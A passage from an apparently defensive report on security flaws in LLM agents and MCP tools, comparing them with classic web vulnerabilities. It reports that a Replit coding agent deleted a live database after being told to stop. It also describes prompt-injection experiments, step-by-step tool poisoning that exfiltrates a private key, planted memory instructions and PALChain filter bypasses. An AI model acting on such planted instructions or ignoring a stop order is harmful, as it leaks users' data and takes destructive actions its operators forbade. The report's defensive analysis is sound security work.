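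- **Planted review:** he hides an instruction in a concert review, which the assistant reads when an innocent user asks about the concert.

The researchers ran each scenario ten times per model in April 2026. They also repeated the attacks with a "hardened" prompt that listed the permitted addresses and instructed the model to refuse all others. The hardened prompt stopped every direct attack, so the table shows results for both prompts only for the planted review. The numbers are successes out of ten.

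| Model | Port probing | Data leak | State change | Blind request | Planted review | Planted review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
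| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The website's code was equally vulnerable in every row. A developer who tested it only with GPT-5.2 might have thought it was safe and then exposed the administrative service by switching to a cheaper model.

The models' refusals also had little to do with how harmful a request was. GPT-oss never leaked the users' details, but it made the destructive request in all ten runs when the server confirmed the change. It made none of the blind requests, which would have had the same effect. Differences in the wording of the attacks may explain some of this, but a model that refuses to read a sensitive page may still delete something.

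The list of permitted addresses was only text in the prompt, so the model had to apply it, although Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write that the list catches bad requests before the model's reasoning can act on them. Llama failed to apply it when the planted review claimed that the internal address had just been added to the list.

They also suggest that hardening the prompt made Llama more vulnerable, since its result rose from six to ten. The experiment can't establish this, because the attack on the hardened prompt added the false claim about the list, so the attack and the defence changed at the same time.

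### Does the model only carry old flaws?

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the model "usually does not create the underlying vulnerability itself" but carries the attacker's influence to it. TicketOracle can't confirm this because the researchers put the vulnerability there on purpose, so the recorded cases are better evidence.

One way to check the claim is to imagine that the attacker could call the tool directly, without the model. Bytebot would still run a command hidden in a file path, and the company with the chatbot would still hand over strangers' orders. Jinja2 would still evaluate the attacker's expressions, and DeepSeek's site would still have displayed a script as live content. The claim fits these cases well, because each flaw was in ordinary code and the programmer could have fixed it there without making the model any harder to fool.

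It fits text-to-SQL less well. Without the model, LlamaIndex's feature is a program that runs any SQL it receives. Database administrators use such programs every day, and nobody calls them SQL injection flaws. The danger comes from letting strangers operate the program through a model. Among older security mistakes, this is closer to leaving the administrator's console open to the public than to forgetting a parameterised query. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian themselves say that prepared statements, another name for parameterised queries, are insufficient when the model writes the query's structure.

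Generated code raises the same difficulty, but Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian exclude it from their study because it isn't a traditional web flaw. Their claim is therefore limited to the cases where it is most likely to be true.

Researchers disagree about whether such features are vulnerable. Sun and colleagues don't count a tool that is supposed to run arbitrary commands, because calling it is expected behaviour. That rule would probably exclude LlamaIndex's text-to-SQL feature and many of the frameworks that Liu and colleagues reported. Yet the official record classes the LlamaIndex case as SQL injection. Totals that combine these studies therefore mix different definitions of a vulnerability.

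The exclusion makes sense for a programmer testing a tool on its own, but it is less useful to the school, which loses its student records whether or not the library worked as intended.

### Exploitation becomes a matter of probability

An ordinary injection flaw is usually predictable. If an attacker finds input that works and nothing else changes, the same input will work again tomorrow. With a model in between, each attempt depends on several uncertain steps:

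P(success) = P(the model calls the right tool) × P(it writes a harmful argument, given that call) × P(the sink acts on the argument, given both)

When an attacker can send an argument straight to the vulnerable code, the first two probabilities are 1, and the third is normally either 0 or 1. When a model sits between the attacker and the code, the first two become uncertain. Bytebot has 16 tools with overlapping purposes, so the model may choose a harmless one. Sun and colleagues note that the model may also choose the vulnerable tool but rewrite an argument that looks malicious. Pedro and colleagues saw slight differences between runs even with the model's randomness set to its minimum.

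A low success rate protects a system only if the attacker has few chances. If a malicious message works one time in twenty and the attempts are independent, 59 attempts give the attacker about a 95% chance of at least one success. A tester would need just as many attempts to have the same chance of noticing the flaw.

TicketOracle's zeros are hard to interpret. An attack that worked a quarter of the time would still fail all ten attempts in about 6% of tests. The attempts also weren't independent, because the researchers made all ten in a single conversation. The model's earlier refusals stayed in its context, and Claude Opus 4.6's refusals became shorter and firmer as the port-probing test went on. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were clearly more resistant than Llama, but these results don't give a reliable upper limit on how often an attack would succeed in fresh conversations.

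An attack's success also depends on its wording. Pedro and colleagues had to simplify most of their attacks for the weaker models because the longer versions confused them. A fixed list of test messages may therefore miss a flaw that different wording would expose. The 34 applications that Liu and colleagues failed to exploit are not necessarily safe, since the attacks could have failed because of the model's randomness, a protective prompt or a sandbox.

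Automated tests can also report attacks that never happened, because a model may invent a plausible result for a command that no program has run. Liu and colleagues therefore first asked each application three questions that a model would struggle to answer without running code, such as what the hash of a random string is (a fixed-length code computed from the string). They began the harmful tests only if the application answered at least two correctly.

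Sun and colleagues instead monitor the sinks, so their system detects when an argument reaches one. It scores each prompt by how far the attack got, then revises the wording to correct either the choice of tool or the argument. It missed 7.7% of the flaws in their comparison, while two earlier tools missed between 63.8% and 73.1%. It raised no false alarms, largely because it reports a flaw only after exploiting it, while the earlier tools had false alarm rates of 24.6% to 43.1%.

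Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing a tool's code without a model. If they send bytebot's file-writing function a hostile path, it either runs the hidden command or doesn't, and they can repeat the test after every change. The school can't test LlamaIndex's feature this way, because a statement that deletes a table is a valid argument. The school can only check what the database account can do.

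## Which attacks on agents have no close counterpart in ordinary software?

A hidden shell command or an unchecked web address is an old flaw, even when a model passes it to the tool. Agents can also do harm when every tool works as its programmer intended. Some of these failures resemble older problems, though often the older problem is a malicious software package or a careless employee rather than an injection flaw.

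### Tool descriptions that contain instructions

Because the model reads the description of every loaded tool, whoever writes a description can put instructions in it. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the name "tool poisoning" for this attack and demonstrated it on Cursor, a coding assistant, using a tool that adds two numbers:

1. The user connects Cursor to the attacker's MCP server, and Cursor loads the tool's description into the model's input. The description contains an instruction to read the user's private login key and pass it along in a spare argument.
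2. The user asks for a sum.
3. The agent reads the key file and calls the tool with the two numbers and the key.
4. Cursor asks the user to approve the call, but shows a simplified summary in which the key is not visible.
5. The server returns the correct sum, and the attacker has the key.

The closest counterpart in ordinary software is a malicious library, which has the same effect. But the library's own code does the stealing, and a reviewer could find it, whereas this tool's code only adds numbers.

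The poisoned tool doesn't have to run. In a second demonstration, Invariant Labs also connected Cursor to a trusted server for sending email. The addition tool's description contained a false rule about email, and Cursor then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named someone else. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack on 45 real MCP servers. They counted an attack as successful only if the model called a legitimate tool on the attacker's behalf, which happened in 36.5% of cases on average.

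A malicious library can do something similar, because it shares memory with the rest of the program and can replace another library's email function. MCP servers are separate programs, but one server's description can still change how an agent uses another server, because all the descriptions end up in the same model's input. In ordinary software, one server's documentation can't change how a client uses another.

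Poisoned descriptions also differ from instructions planted in a web page or a tool's result. Wang and colleagues took attack texts from InjecAgent, an older test that places the attack in a tool's result, and put them in descriptions instead. On the one model they tried, Qwen3-8B, the success rate fell to almost zero, while texts written for descriptions worked 14% of the time, or 42% with the model's reasoning mode on. They suggest that a result gets the model's attention because it is the newest text in the input. A description is one of many, so the attacker has to specify when the model should act and give a plausible reason. A developer who has tested an agent only against instructions planted in web pages therefore knows little about how it handles poisoned descriptions.

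Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, sorted tool poisoning attacks into 25 classes and matched each to an entry in the CWE catalogue. They placed the basic poisoned description under the general entry for injection (CWE-74), and a description that misdirects another tool under the confused deputy (CWE-441). They also audited the code of 12 agent frameworks and found no deliberate defence in any of them. The vendors rejected all five of their reports, which Shaikh and Montaruli take as a sign that nobody accepts responsibility for the problem.

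They also tried a pattern-matching scanner that runs the recommended checks on descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Some misses are unsurprising because only 26 of the scenarios put their text in the description field. But attackers can also evade such patterns by rewording their text, as with other prompt injections.

### Getting the agent to choose the attacker's tool

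An attacker can also write a tool description that contains no instructions but makes the model likely to choose the tool. When an agent has many tools, a search program called a retriever first shortlists those that seem relevant to the user's request, and the model then chooses from the shortlist. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an attacker who can't see either step in the target. He builds his own imitation of the retriever and the model, revises his tool's name and description until the tool is usually chosen, and then publishes it. In *ToolTweak* (2025), a similar process raised the rate at which agents chose a tool from about 20% to as much as 81%.

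Look-alike tools for agents are a direct equivalent of look-alike packages, which attackers name one letter away from popular ones to catch programmers who mistype. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a malicious server that copies the name, description and claimed maker of a trusted document scanner, so that the user or the model picks the wrong one. Both attacks work because nothing verifies who made the package or tool, so signed identities would help against both.

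A signature doesn't stop an attacker from giving an honestly named tool a description tuned to make agents choose it. That attack is more like search-engine spam, in which a website's owner fills a page with phrases chosen to raise its ranking. A programmer usually chooses a library once and can investigate it first, while an agent may choose a tool again at every request, based on a few lines of text. The attacker may gain only extra business, but the attack becomes a security problem if the tool then receives private data or returns false results.

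*ToolTweak* also reports that two defences made the choice of tool more even. One rewrites each description before the model reads it, and the other removes text to which a language model assigns a low probability. The second would probably do little against the attack in *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026), whose stated aim is to produce a description that nobody can tell from a harmless one.

### Tools that change after approval

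The malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration switched to a hostile description only after the user had approved it. Invariant Labs compares this to malicious packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python libraries. The comparison is good but slightly understates the risk of MCP. PyPI doesn't let anyone replace a published file, so an attacker has to release a new version, and a program set to use only the old version is safe. An MCP server, however, can send a new description under the same name.

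Shaikh and Montaruli classify the change as a "time-of-check to time-of-use" flaw (CWE-367), in which a program checks something that then changes before the program uses it. This match is much closer than most of those between agent attacks and older weaknesses, because both the mistake and the basic remedy are the same. The host can store a fingerprint of the description the user approved and ask the user again if the description no longer matches. This reliably catches a changed description, but a remote server can still change its code without changing the description.

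The public MCP registry doesn't make such checks easy. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 servers listed there in August 2026. The registry keeps a history of each server's general description, packages and network address, but no record of its individual tools. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed while keeping the same identifiers, for example by rewriting the description. More worryingly, 370 of the 8,900 (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these changes may well be innocent, since companies often rewrite descriptions and change hosting providers. But neither the registry nor the protocol alerts people who have already installed the server, so they would get no warning of a hostile move either.

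### Instructions that wait in the agent's memory

Agents that keep notes between conversations are open to an attack similar to stored cross-site scripting, in which a script left in a website comment runs in a later visitor's browser. Suppose an attacker tells the shop's agent that customers should now send returns to a new address, which is his own. The agent saves this in its notes. A week later it loads the notes while helping another customer and gives her the attacker's address. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, call this cross-session stored prompt injection and divide it into four stages: injection, persistence, incorporation (when the saved text re-enters the model's input) and activation (when it changes what the agent does).

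They tested it with 486 cases in simulated e-commerce, travel and finance businesses. The agent had 14 tools in each, including tools for files, email and memory. In every case the researchers started a fresh system and gave the agent the attacker's request. They then ended the session and deleted the conversation but kept whatever the agent had saved. A new session began with an ordinary request from a victim. They ran each case three times and measured

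P(success) = P(saved) × P(loaded, given saved) × P(acted on, given loaded).

The attack succeeded in 41.9% of attempts on average. The table gives each model's results in per cent, averaged over the three businesses.

| Model | Saved | Loaded, if saved | Acted on, if loaded | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98 | 98 | 67 | 64 |
| GPT-5 mini | 68 | 89 | 79 | 47 |
| GLM-5.1 | 48 | 96 | 89 | 40 |
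| MiniMax-M2.7 | 83 | 78 | 63 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 72 | 25 | 17 |

GLM and MiniMax have the same overall rate for different reasons. GLM saved fewer than half of the attacks but acted on nearly all those it loaded, while MiniMax saved most of them and lost some at each later stage. Llama saved almost everything but then mostly failed to act on it, so its low score probably doesn't mean that it is safer. Where an agent stores the text also matters. The attacker's text always comes back if the agent loads the file at the start of every session, but only about half the time if the agent has to search its memory.

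Success depended most on the attacker's aim. Attempts to plant false facts worked 73.6% of the time, attempts to change the agent's actions 35.5%, and attempts to bias its choices only 6.8%. Planting false facts is the least like cross-site scripting, since an ordinary program will also use a false record in its database, and the older name for this would be vandalism or fraud. Changing the agent's actions is a closer parallel because the saved text does the job of the script.

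The effect in those cases is close to the classic one, since the attack uses the victim's session and the attacker doesn't need to be present, but the causes differ more. A website can convert every comment into harmless text because visitors never need a comment to run, whereas an agent's memory is useful only if it influences what the agent does later. The agent may also save a summary in its own words, so a search for the original text would find nothing. Shaikh and Montaruli classify one kind of persistent attack as prototype pollution (CWE-1321), a JavaScript flaw in which an attacker alters a template that other parts of the program inherit from. This loose match suggests that the catalogue has no good one.

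Xie and colleagues also tried four open-source detectors of harmful or injected prompts. The best one flagged 14.8% of the attacks in the first session and 36.2% when the saved text came back.

Their success rates apply to a system where the attacker and the victim share the agent's stored state. Many products give each user a separate memory, so an attacker would have to plant his text in something the victim's agent reads, such as a web page, and that extra step can fail. Also, none of the five models is from Anthropic or Google.

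### Damage without an attacker

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database even though he had told it to stop making changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

An agent can do this kind of damage without an attacker, by choosing the wrong tool, giving the right tool too broad an argument, or adding a step that nobody requested. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that deletes files in active use because their names match the word "old". Similarly, if a staff member at the shop asks the agent to tidy up duplicate orders, the model may write a database statement that also removes repeat purchases. The statement is valid, so the shop's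 code runs it, and the database deletes the orders if the agent's account has permission.

Excess permissions turned a small mistake into a large one here, as they can in any kind of software. But the mistake itself differs from an ordinary bug, which a programmer can usually fix by finding the faulty line, correcting it and adding a test to keep it from returning. The shop's code has no faulty line to correct, because the error came from the model misinterpreting a vague request, and it might interpret the same request correctly tomorrow. The failure is more like that of an employee who has an administrator's password and misunderstands an instruction.

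Companies have long protected themselves against such employees with restricted accounts, backups and a second person's approval for drastic changes. These measures don't depend on why someone issued a bad command, so they should work for agents too. Replit responded with one of these measures. Lemkin's instruction to stop, however, was only text in the model's input, like the list of permitted addresses in the TicketOracle experiment.

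Approval is harder to organise if the host can't tell which tools are dangerous. MCP lets a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but these annotations are optional, and *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% of tools in a random sample lacked safety annotations. Agents are also doing more that can go wrong. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites research by Stein on 177,436 published tools, which found that tools that directly change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

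### Loops and runaway bills

Because the model's output determines whether the agent takes another step, the basic loop doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop. An attacker could file two tickets, each with a note that the missing details are in the other. The agent might notice that the tickets refer to each other, or it might keep rereading them until something interrupts it.

The cost can grow faster than the number of steps, because each new prompt contains the whole previous one. If the first prompt has b tokens and every step adds k more, the model processes

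T(n) = nb + k × n(n − 1)/2

tokens in n calls. With a first prompt of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 more per step, 100 calls come to about 5.5 million tokens, and 200 calls to about 21 million. Doubling the length of the loop nearly quadruples the work. In practice the growth is often slower, because programs compress long conversations and many providers charge less for repeated text.

Denial of service is a well-known related attack, particularly the kind in which a small input causes a great deal of work. Web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines, have had almost the same problem for decades. Some websites generate new links endlessly, and a crawler without a limit follows them forever. In both cases the mistake is a missing limit. An attack on an agent is more likely to cause a large bill than an outage, but companies that rent computing power by the second already face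 that risk from ordinary traffic.

The old remedy of a fixed limit works well here. Ordinary code can count the steps, tokens and money an agent uses and stop it at the limit, and no wording in a ticket can change the count. The limit is hard to choose because a coding agent may legitimately make hundreds of calls in a single turn. A low limit would interrupt useful work, and a high one would still allow an expensive mistake.

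Another failure that doesn't require an attacker is a loop that makes 10,000 unintended calls to an outside service. Syed and colleagues list it among agent failures as an illustration, not a recorded incident.

### Old flaws that stay in the code around the model

Some classic flaws can't occur in the model itself. A model is a very large set of numbers that a program combines with the numbers representing the input. The input can't overwrite a return address, as in a buffer overflow, because the model has none. Each token is an entry from a fixed vocabulary.

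The program that does the model's arithmetic is ordinary software, however, and programmers often write parts of it in languages that allow memory errors. In 2024 Cisco's Talos security team reported buffer overflows in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, that an attacker could trigger with a specially made model file. These flaws have the same cause, effect and remedy as buffer overflows in other software.

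The tools also have many old flaws. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, looked for MCP servers that could be made to read files outside their intended area. Starting from a catalogue of 21,097 servers, they confirmed 150 cases by planting fake credentials on a test machine and checking whether a tool returned them. In 144 cases, a plain file path was enough. This is path traversal (CWE-22), one of the oldest flaws in web servers.

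One of their examples is a flaw in Anthropic's own server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. A tool for adding files to a project didn't check that the files were inside the project's folder. An attacker who influenced the tool's input could have the agent add the user's private key, and a second tool, which displays recent changes, would then reveal it. Anthropic fixed the flaw, listed as CVE-2026-27735, by using Git's standard command, which refuses files from outside the project. The researchers tested the tools without a model, so their results show what the tools would do once called, but not how often an attacker could get an agent to call them.

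Race conditions, in which the outcome depends on the order of events, are also flaws in the code around the model. A server may check that a file is in a permitted folder and then open it. Between those steps, an attacker can replace the file with a link to one outside that folder. The model can't have this flaw while it calculates a token, because its input doesn't change during the calculation.

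In ordinary software, the gap between a check and the action that depends on it is often a fraction of a second. An agent can make that gap much longer, which leaves more time for the facts to change, whether through an attack or by chance. For example, an agent may look up an order, spend a minute reading other documents and then issue a refund based on what it saw at the start. If a staff member has refunded the same order in the meantime, the customer gets paid twice. The shop can prevent this in the usual way, by having the refund function lock the order and check it again before any money moves.

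## What do recorded vulnerabilities and incidents show?

Experiments and individual cases show that a flaw is possible, but not how common it is. Public vulnerability records give a rough idea of which flaws occur in the agents people actually use. Most of the flaws recorded so far are familiar from ordinary software, but developers have had much more trouble fixing the ones that involve the model.

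### 221 flaws in 50 popular agents

The broadest count comes from Shen and colleagues, who searched GitHub, the largest public site for open-source code, for "llm agent" and took the 100 projects with the most stars, which users give to projects they like. They added projects from two curated lists, then dropped duplicates, programs that weren't agents and anything with fewer than 1,000 stars. This left 123 projects, and they studied the 50 with the most stars. The projects included coding assistants, data-analysis programs, text-to-SQL tools and general frameworks such as LangChain.

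The researchers searched the CVE database, the projects' security advisories and their public issue trackers, because developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. They found 221 flaws. The records used 58 different CWE labels, many of which overlapped, so the researchers sorted the flaws by hand into 14 broader types.

Code injection was the most common type, with 48 flaws, followed by path traversal with 39 and faulty authentication or authorisation with 35. Shen and colleagues explain that many agents have to run code to do their work, that agents handle so many files and other resources that developers overlook some checks, and that developers often put features ahead of permissions. The flaws had an average CVSS score of 7.89, and 74.1% were rated high or critical.

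These figures are better evidence of the mix of flaws than of how many an average agent has. More people look for flaws in popular projects, and a few heavily examined ones may account for a large part of the total. The sample also leaves out commercial agents whose code isn't public.

To find out what was new about these flaws, the researchers divided an agent into seven components and assigned each flaw to one. They call a flaw agent-specific if exploiting it necessarily involves the program's prompts, its model or its retrieval system, which finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the model's input. By this definition, 82 of the 221 flaws (37.1%) are agent-specific.

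| Where the flaw is | Flaws | Agent-specific |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | 95 | 0 |
| Tools | 68 | 52 |
| Display of results | 29 | 3 |
| Retrieval system | 12 | 12 |
| Parser that reads the model's output | 7 | 7 |
| Prompt management | 5 | 5 |
| Model | 3 | 3 |
| Outside the application | 2 | 0 |

The user-interface flaws are the kind any web application might have, such as missing permission checks and file paths that outsiders can control. An attacker can exploit them without involving the model, and programmers already know how to fix them.

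In 52 of the 68 tool flaws, including LlamaIndex's text-to-SQL flaw, the program passed the model's output to a tool without checking it properly. In another 15, the program did the same with the user's own input, and the last was a secret key written into the code. The high proportion involving model output isn't surprising, since most of what an agent's tools receive comes from the model. Programmers may also be used to checking form fields but think of the model's output as something their own program produced. And if a tool is meant to run any code it receives, it is hard to say what a proper check would be.

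The label "agent-specific" can be misleading, because it describes where a flaw is, not what caused it. For example, the researchers apply the label to CVE-2024-11958, a flaw in a LlamaIndex component that searches documents stored in a DuckDB database. The component joined the search text directly to a SQL query. This is the same mistake as in the shop's careless order lookup, and a parameterised query would prevent it. An attacker could use the database's own features to write a file to the server, then install an add-on that runs shell commands and take control of the machine.

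LangChain's sitemap loader is a similar case. It reads a file that lists a website's pages, fetches each page and adds it to the agent's document collection. An attacker could list an address on the company's internal network, so that the loader would collect private pages that users could later ask the agent about. The attacker could also make the file list itself, so that the loader would never stop. An ordinary web crawler could have both flaws.

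A narrower count includes only the flaws in which the model's output causes trouble in a tool, a parser or the user's browser. These 62 flaws, 28% of the total, are closer to the number of model-mediated flaws. By this count, roughly seven in ten recorded flaws in popular agents don't depend on what the model writes.

### Which repairs worked

Developers usually responded quickly. They mitigated 133 of the 221 flaws (60.2%) within 60 days, the cut-off Shen and colleagues chose, and another 26 later. The median time was 11 days. Developers ignored or disputed the reports of 52 flaws. For the remaining 10, most of which involved unchecked model output, they acknowledged a risk but changed nothing.

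However, attackers could still exploit 43 of the 159 flaws that developers tried to mitigate. Another 12 were exploitable only if a user configured the program badly, and the remaining 104 were no longer exploitable. Including the flaws that nobody tried to fix, 105 flaws (47.5% of the total) had no proper remedy.

Flaws caused by unchecked model output were much harder to repair. There were only 52 of them, but they account for 24 of the 43 failed repairs. So at least 46% of these flaws remained after an attempted repair, compared with 11% of all the others.

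The choice of remedy explains part of this. Developers most often added a filter for unsafe input (93 flaws), probably because a filter takes only a few lines of code. They replaced the risky code with a safer design for 34 flaws and isolated it from the rest of the system for only two. Incomplete filters were involved in 24 of the 43 failures. In another 17, the developers had only published a warning or moved the code to a package labelled experimental.

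### The PALChain filter

Filtering failed repeatedly in PALChain, a LangChain module. PALChain answers logic and arithmetic questions by having a model write a short Python program, which it then runs. The first version ran whatever the model wrote, so an attacker who could influence the question could make PALChain run operating system commands (CVE-2023-36258).

LangChain's developers responded by parsing the program before running it, much as SQLCHECK parses a query. The new check rejected programs that imported other code or called any of four dangerous functions by name. Researchers soon got around it with a built-in Python function that also imports code but wasn't on the list. The bypass became CVE-2023-44467, and the developers added the function to the list.

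Researchers then used Python's introspection features, which let a program examine its own objects. A program can look up the type of an empty piece of text and follow links from there to a function that runs commands, without mentioning a forbidden function in the usual way. The developers blocked eight more names, but many other routes remained. One developer finally wrote that a filter that lists what to forbid, instead of what to allow, is "impossible to guarantee".

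Unlike SQLCHECK, PALChain's filter had no programmer-written structure to compare the program with. It had to determine whether a whole program was dangerous, and Python offers too many ways to do the same thing.

Ordinary software had this problem long before language models. Python once included a module for running untrusted programs with restricted powers, but Python's developers disabled it in 2003 because they couldn't easily fix its security holes. This history alone made the failure of PALChain's filter predictable.

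A list of permitted operations would have been safer. If PALChain had accepted only numbers, brackets and a few arithmetic operators, an attacker could have done little with it. But it could then have answered only simple sums, and its users wanted it to solve problems nobody had anticipated. LangChain's developers eventually moved PALChain to their experimental package, which made the risk clearer to users but did not make the code safer to run.

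### When the dangerous function is the product

Some developers argue that such flaws are features. One of LlamaIndex's developers replied to the text-to-SQL report that there will "ALWAYS be exploits when you have something like text to SQL". In his view, programmers who build the feature into their applications have to understand the risks and use it safely. Under LlamaIndex's security policy, SQL flaws generally don't qualify for a CVE or a reward.

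A developer of Langflow, a program for building agents, gave a similar answer about a component that runs Python code. He thought that even a sandbox would have too many ways to escape, and that administrators should not let outside users run code.

MetaGPT perhaps has the best case for running generated code despite the security risk, because it writes software and has to run that software to test it. If a user asks for a program that cleans up old files, a proper test has to delete files. When someone reported a code injection vulnerability in MetaGPT, one of its developers replied that there is always a trade-off between security and functionality.

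No filter can separate good deletions from bad ones without knowing what the user wants, and LlamaIndex can't know which tables a school considers private. But these limits don't justify every default setting. MetaGPT can test a cleanup program on disposable files in an isolated environment, and LlamaIndex can make a read-only connection the default and require programmers to turn on anything more powerful.

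Shen and colleagues doubt that users will configure these products safely, since many care more about convenience and lack the necessary expertise. They recommend splitting broad tools into narrower ones, for example by replacing a general code runner with separate tools for collecting, processing and plotting data. They consider container isolation useful but limited, because a company with millions of users can hardly start a new container for each session, and a container doesn't help when the agent's job is to change a real database.

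### How agents compare with software in general

Each year MITRE ranks weakness types by how often they appear in CVE records and how severe those records are on average. The latest ranking, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), uses 39,080 CVE records. The table compares this ranking with the flaws in popular agents. The scores come from a Japanese news report, @IT's *「認可の欠落」が4位に急浮上 「最も危険な脆弱性Top 25」MITREが公開* (2026). Where several ranking entries match one type of agent flaw, the table adds their scores, which gives only a rough idea of their combined weight.

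| Type of flaw | Agents: number (share of 221) | Rank in Top 25 | Score in Top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 48 (21.7%) | 10 | 7.57 |
| Path traversal | 39 (17.6%) | 6 | 8.99 |
| Authentication and authorisation | 35 (15.8%) | 4, 17, 19, 21, 24 | 27.58 |
| Cross-site scripting | 20 (9.0%) | 1 | 60.38 |
| Server-side request forgery | 20 (9.0%) | 22 | 3.36 |
| SQL injection | 15 (6.8%) | 2 | 28.72 |
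| Cross-site request forgery | 8 (3.6%) | 3 | 13.64 |
| Command injection | 7 (3.2%) | 9, 23 | 11.00 |
| Memory errors | No such type | 5, 7, 8, 11, 13, 14, 16 | 53.36 |

Code injection is far more prominent in agents. In software in general, cross-site scripting scores about eight times as high as code injection, but the popular agents had more than twice as many code injection flaws as cross-site scripting flaws. Server-side request forgery also ranks much higher for agents. Both differences make sense because agents often run code and fetch web pages for users.

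The absence of memory errors probably has to do with Python rather than with agents, though. LangChain, LlamaIndex and many similar projects use Python, which manages memory automatically. The Top 25 also covers operating systems, browsers and network equipment, where programmers often use languages that allow memory errors. A web application written in Python would lack these errors too, whether or not it used a model.

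The table may also make agents' flaws look more like those of ordinary software than they are. Shen and colleagues made their 14 types by merging existing CWE labels, so a new kind of flaw was unlikely to get its own type.

The most reported weaknesses also aren't always the ones attackers use. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and MITRE has compared it with the flaws that developers and researchers report most often. Operating-system command injection is only ninth in MITRE's Top 25, but it has 20 entries in CISA's catalogue, compared with seven for cross-site scripting and four for SQL injection. Shen and colleagues didn't record whether anyone had exploited the 221 agent flaws, so it's unclear whether code injection is the flaw attackers use most.

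### Is SQL injection now rare?

The NCSC says SQL injection is now rare on websites, which suggests that it faded once programmers had parameterised queries. This supports the warning in the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*.

The Top 25 seems to contradict this, because SQL injection rose from third place to second in 2025. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports almost 1,000 more SQL injection records than the year before. The total number of CVE records also grew, so part of the increase may only reflect more reporting.

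But CVE records count flaws in software products, so they don't measure the share of websites that have them. A careless query in a little-used plug-in can add a record, while a flaw in a company's own website usually adds none. OWASP describes SQL injection as "low frequency/high impact" in its 2025 list of risks for web applications, which is separate from its list for language models. The NCSC could therefore be right about the typical website, even though programmers still make the mistake in hundreds of products.

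Many other old flaws have survived. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue belong to weakness types that have been on the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. CISA blames company culture more than a lack of technical solutions. Even if someone found a complete remedy for prompt injection, it would probably also take many years to reach most agents.

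### Recorded flaws in MCP software

More recent records cover MCP servers, clients and development kits. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched the CVE database for records from January 2025 to February 2026 that mentioned MCP. They found 119, but most were about something else with the same initials, such as computer chips or industrial equipment. After removing these and records that were incomplete or mentioned MCP only in passing, they had 24.

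Seven of the 24 flaws were command injections, five were path traversals and four were other kinds of remote code execution. The rest included missing access checks, a password-like secret written into the code and a pattern-matching rule that an attacker could make extremely slow. Fourteen were rated critical and seven high.

Three of the critical flaws were in Anthropic's server for Git, the same program that let an agent add a user's private key to a project. In one of them, CVE-2025-68144, the server passed a tool's arguments straight to Git's command line, so an attacker could insert a command-line option where the name of a version belonged. The attacker could do this by controlling the client or by using prompt injection to influence the model's call. Anthropic fixed the flaw with ordinary code that checks the arguments.

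Another flaw, in a program called Orval, didn't involve a model. Orval generates code, including code for MCP, from a written specification of a web service. It copied a description from the specification into the generated code without making it safe, so a programmer who used a hostile specification could run the attacker's code while building her own software.

He et al. write that server flaws are mostly injections and path traversals, while flaws in clients and development kits tend to involve access control and connections. Their list of the 24 flaws only partly supports this. All five path traversal flaws were in servers, but eight of the 11 command injection and remote code execution flaws were in clients or development kits. Someone who connects only to well-written servers could still be using a vulnerable client.

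The list is also too short to show how common each type is. It omits two well-known critical flaws the paper itself mentions, one in MCP Inspector and one in a connection program called mcp-remote. The VIPER-MCP project alone led to nearly three times as many CVE numbers as the whole list, all for the few types of flaw it looked for, so a single project like this can change the apparent mix of MCP flaws.

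### Scanning MCP servers for weaknesses

In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 222 open-source Python MCP servers, each with more than 100 stars on GitHub. They used CodeQL and Joern, two programs that search code for risky patterns, and a scanner from Cisco. A language model drafted the search rules for Joern, and the researchers corrected them until they ran properly.

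The scan found at least one possible weakness in 191 of the servers (86%) and 15,962 in total. The five most common types made up about three-quarters of these:

| Weakness | Share of findings |
|---|---|
| Missing authorisation | 30.4% |
| Exposure of sensitive information | 15.9% |
| Missing authentication | 15.3% |
| Improper authentication | 7.4% |
| SQL injection | 6.7% |

These are warnings from automated tools, and the researchers don't say how many were false alarms. Some of the missing login checks may be harmless, because many MCP servers run on a user's own computer and talk only to that user's agent. But such a server could be dangerous if someone later made it available over the internet.

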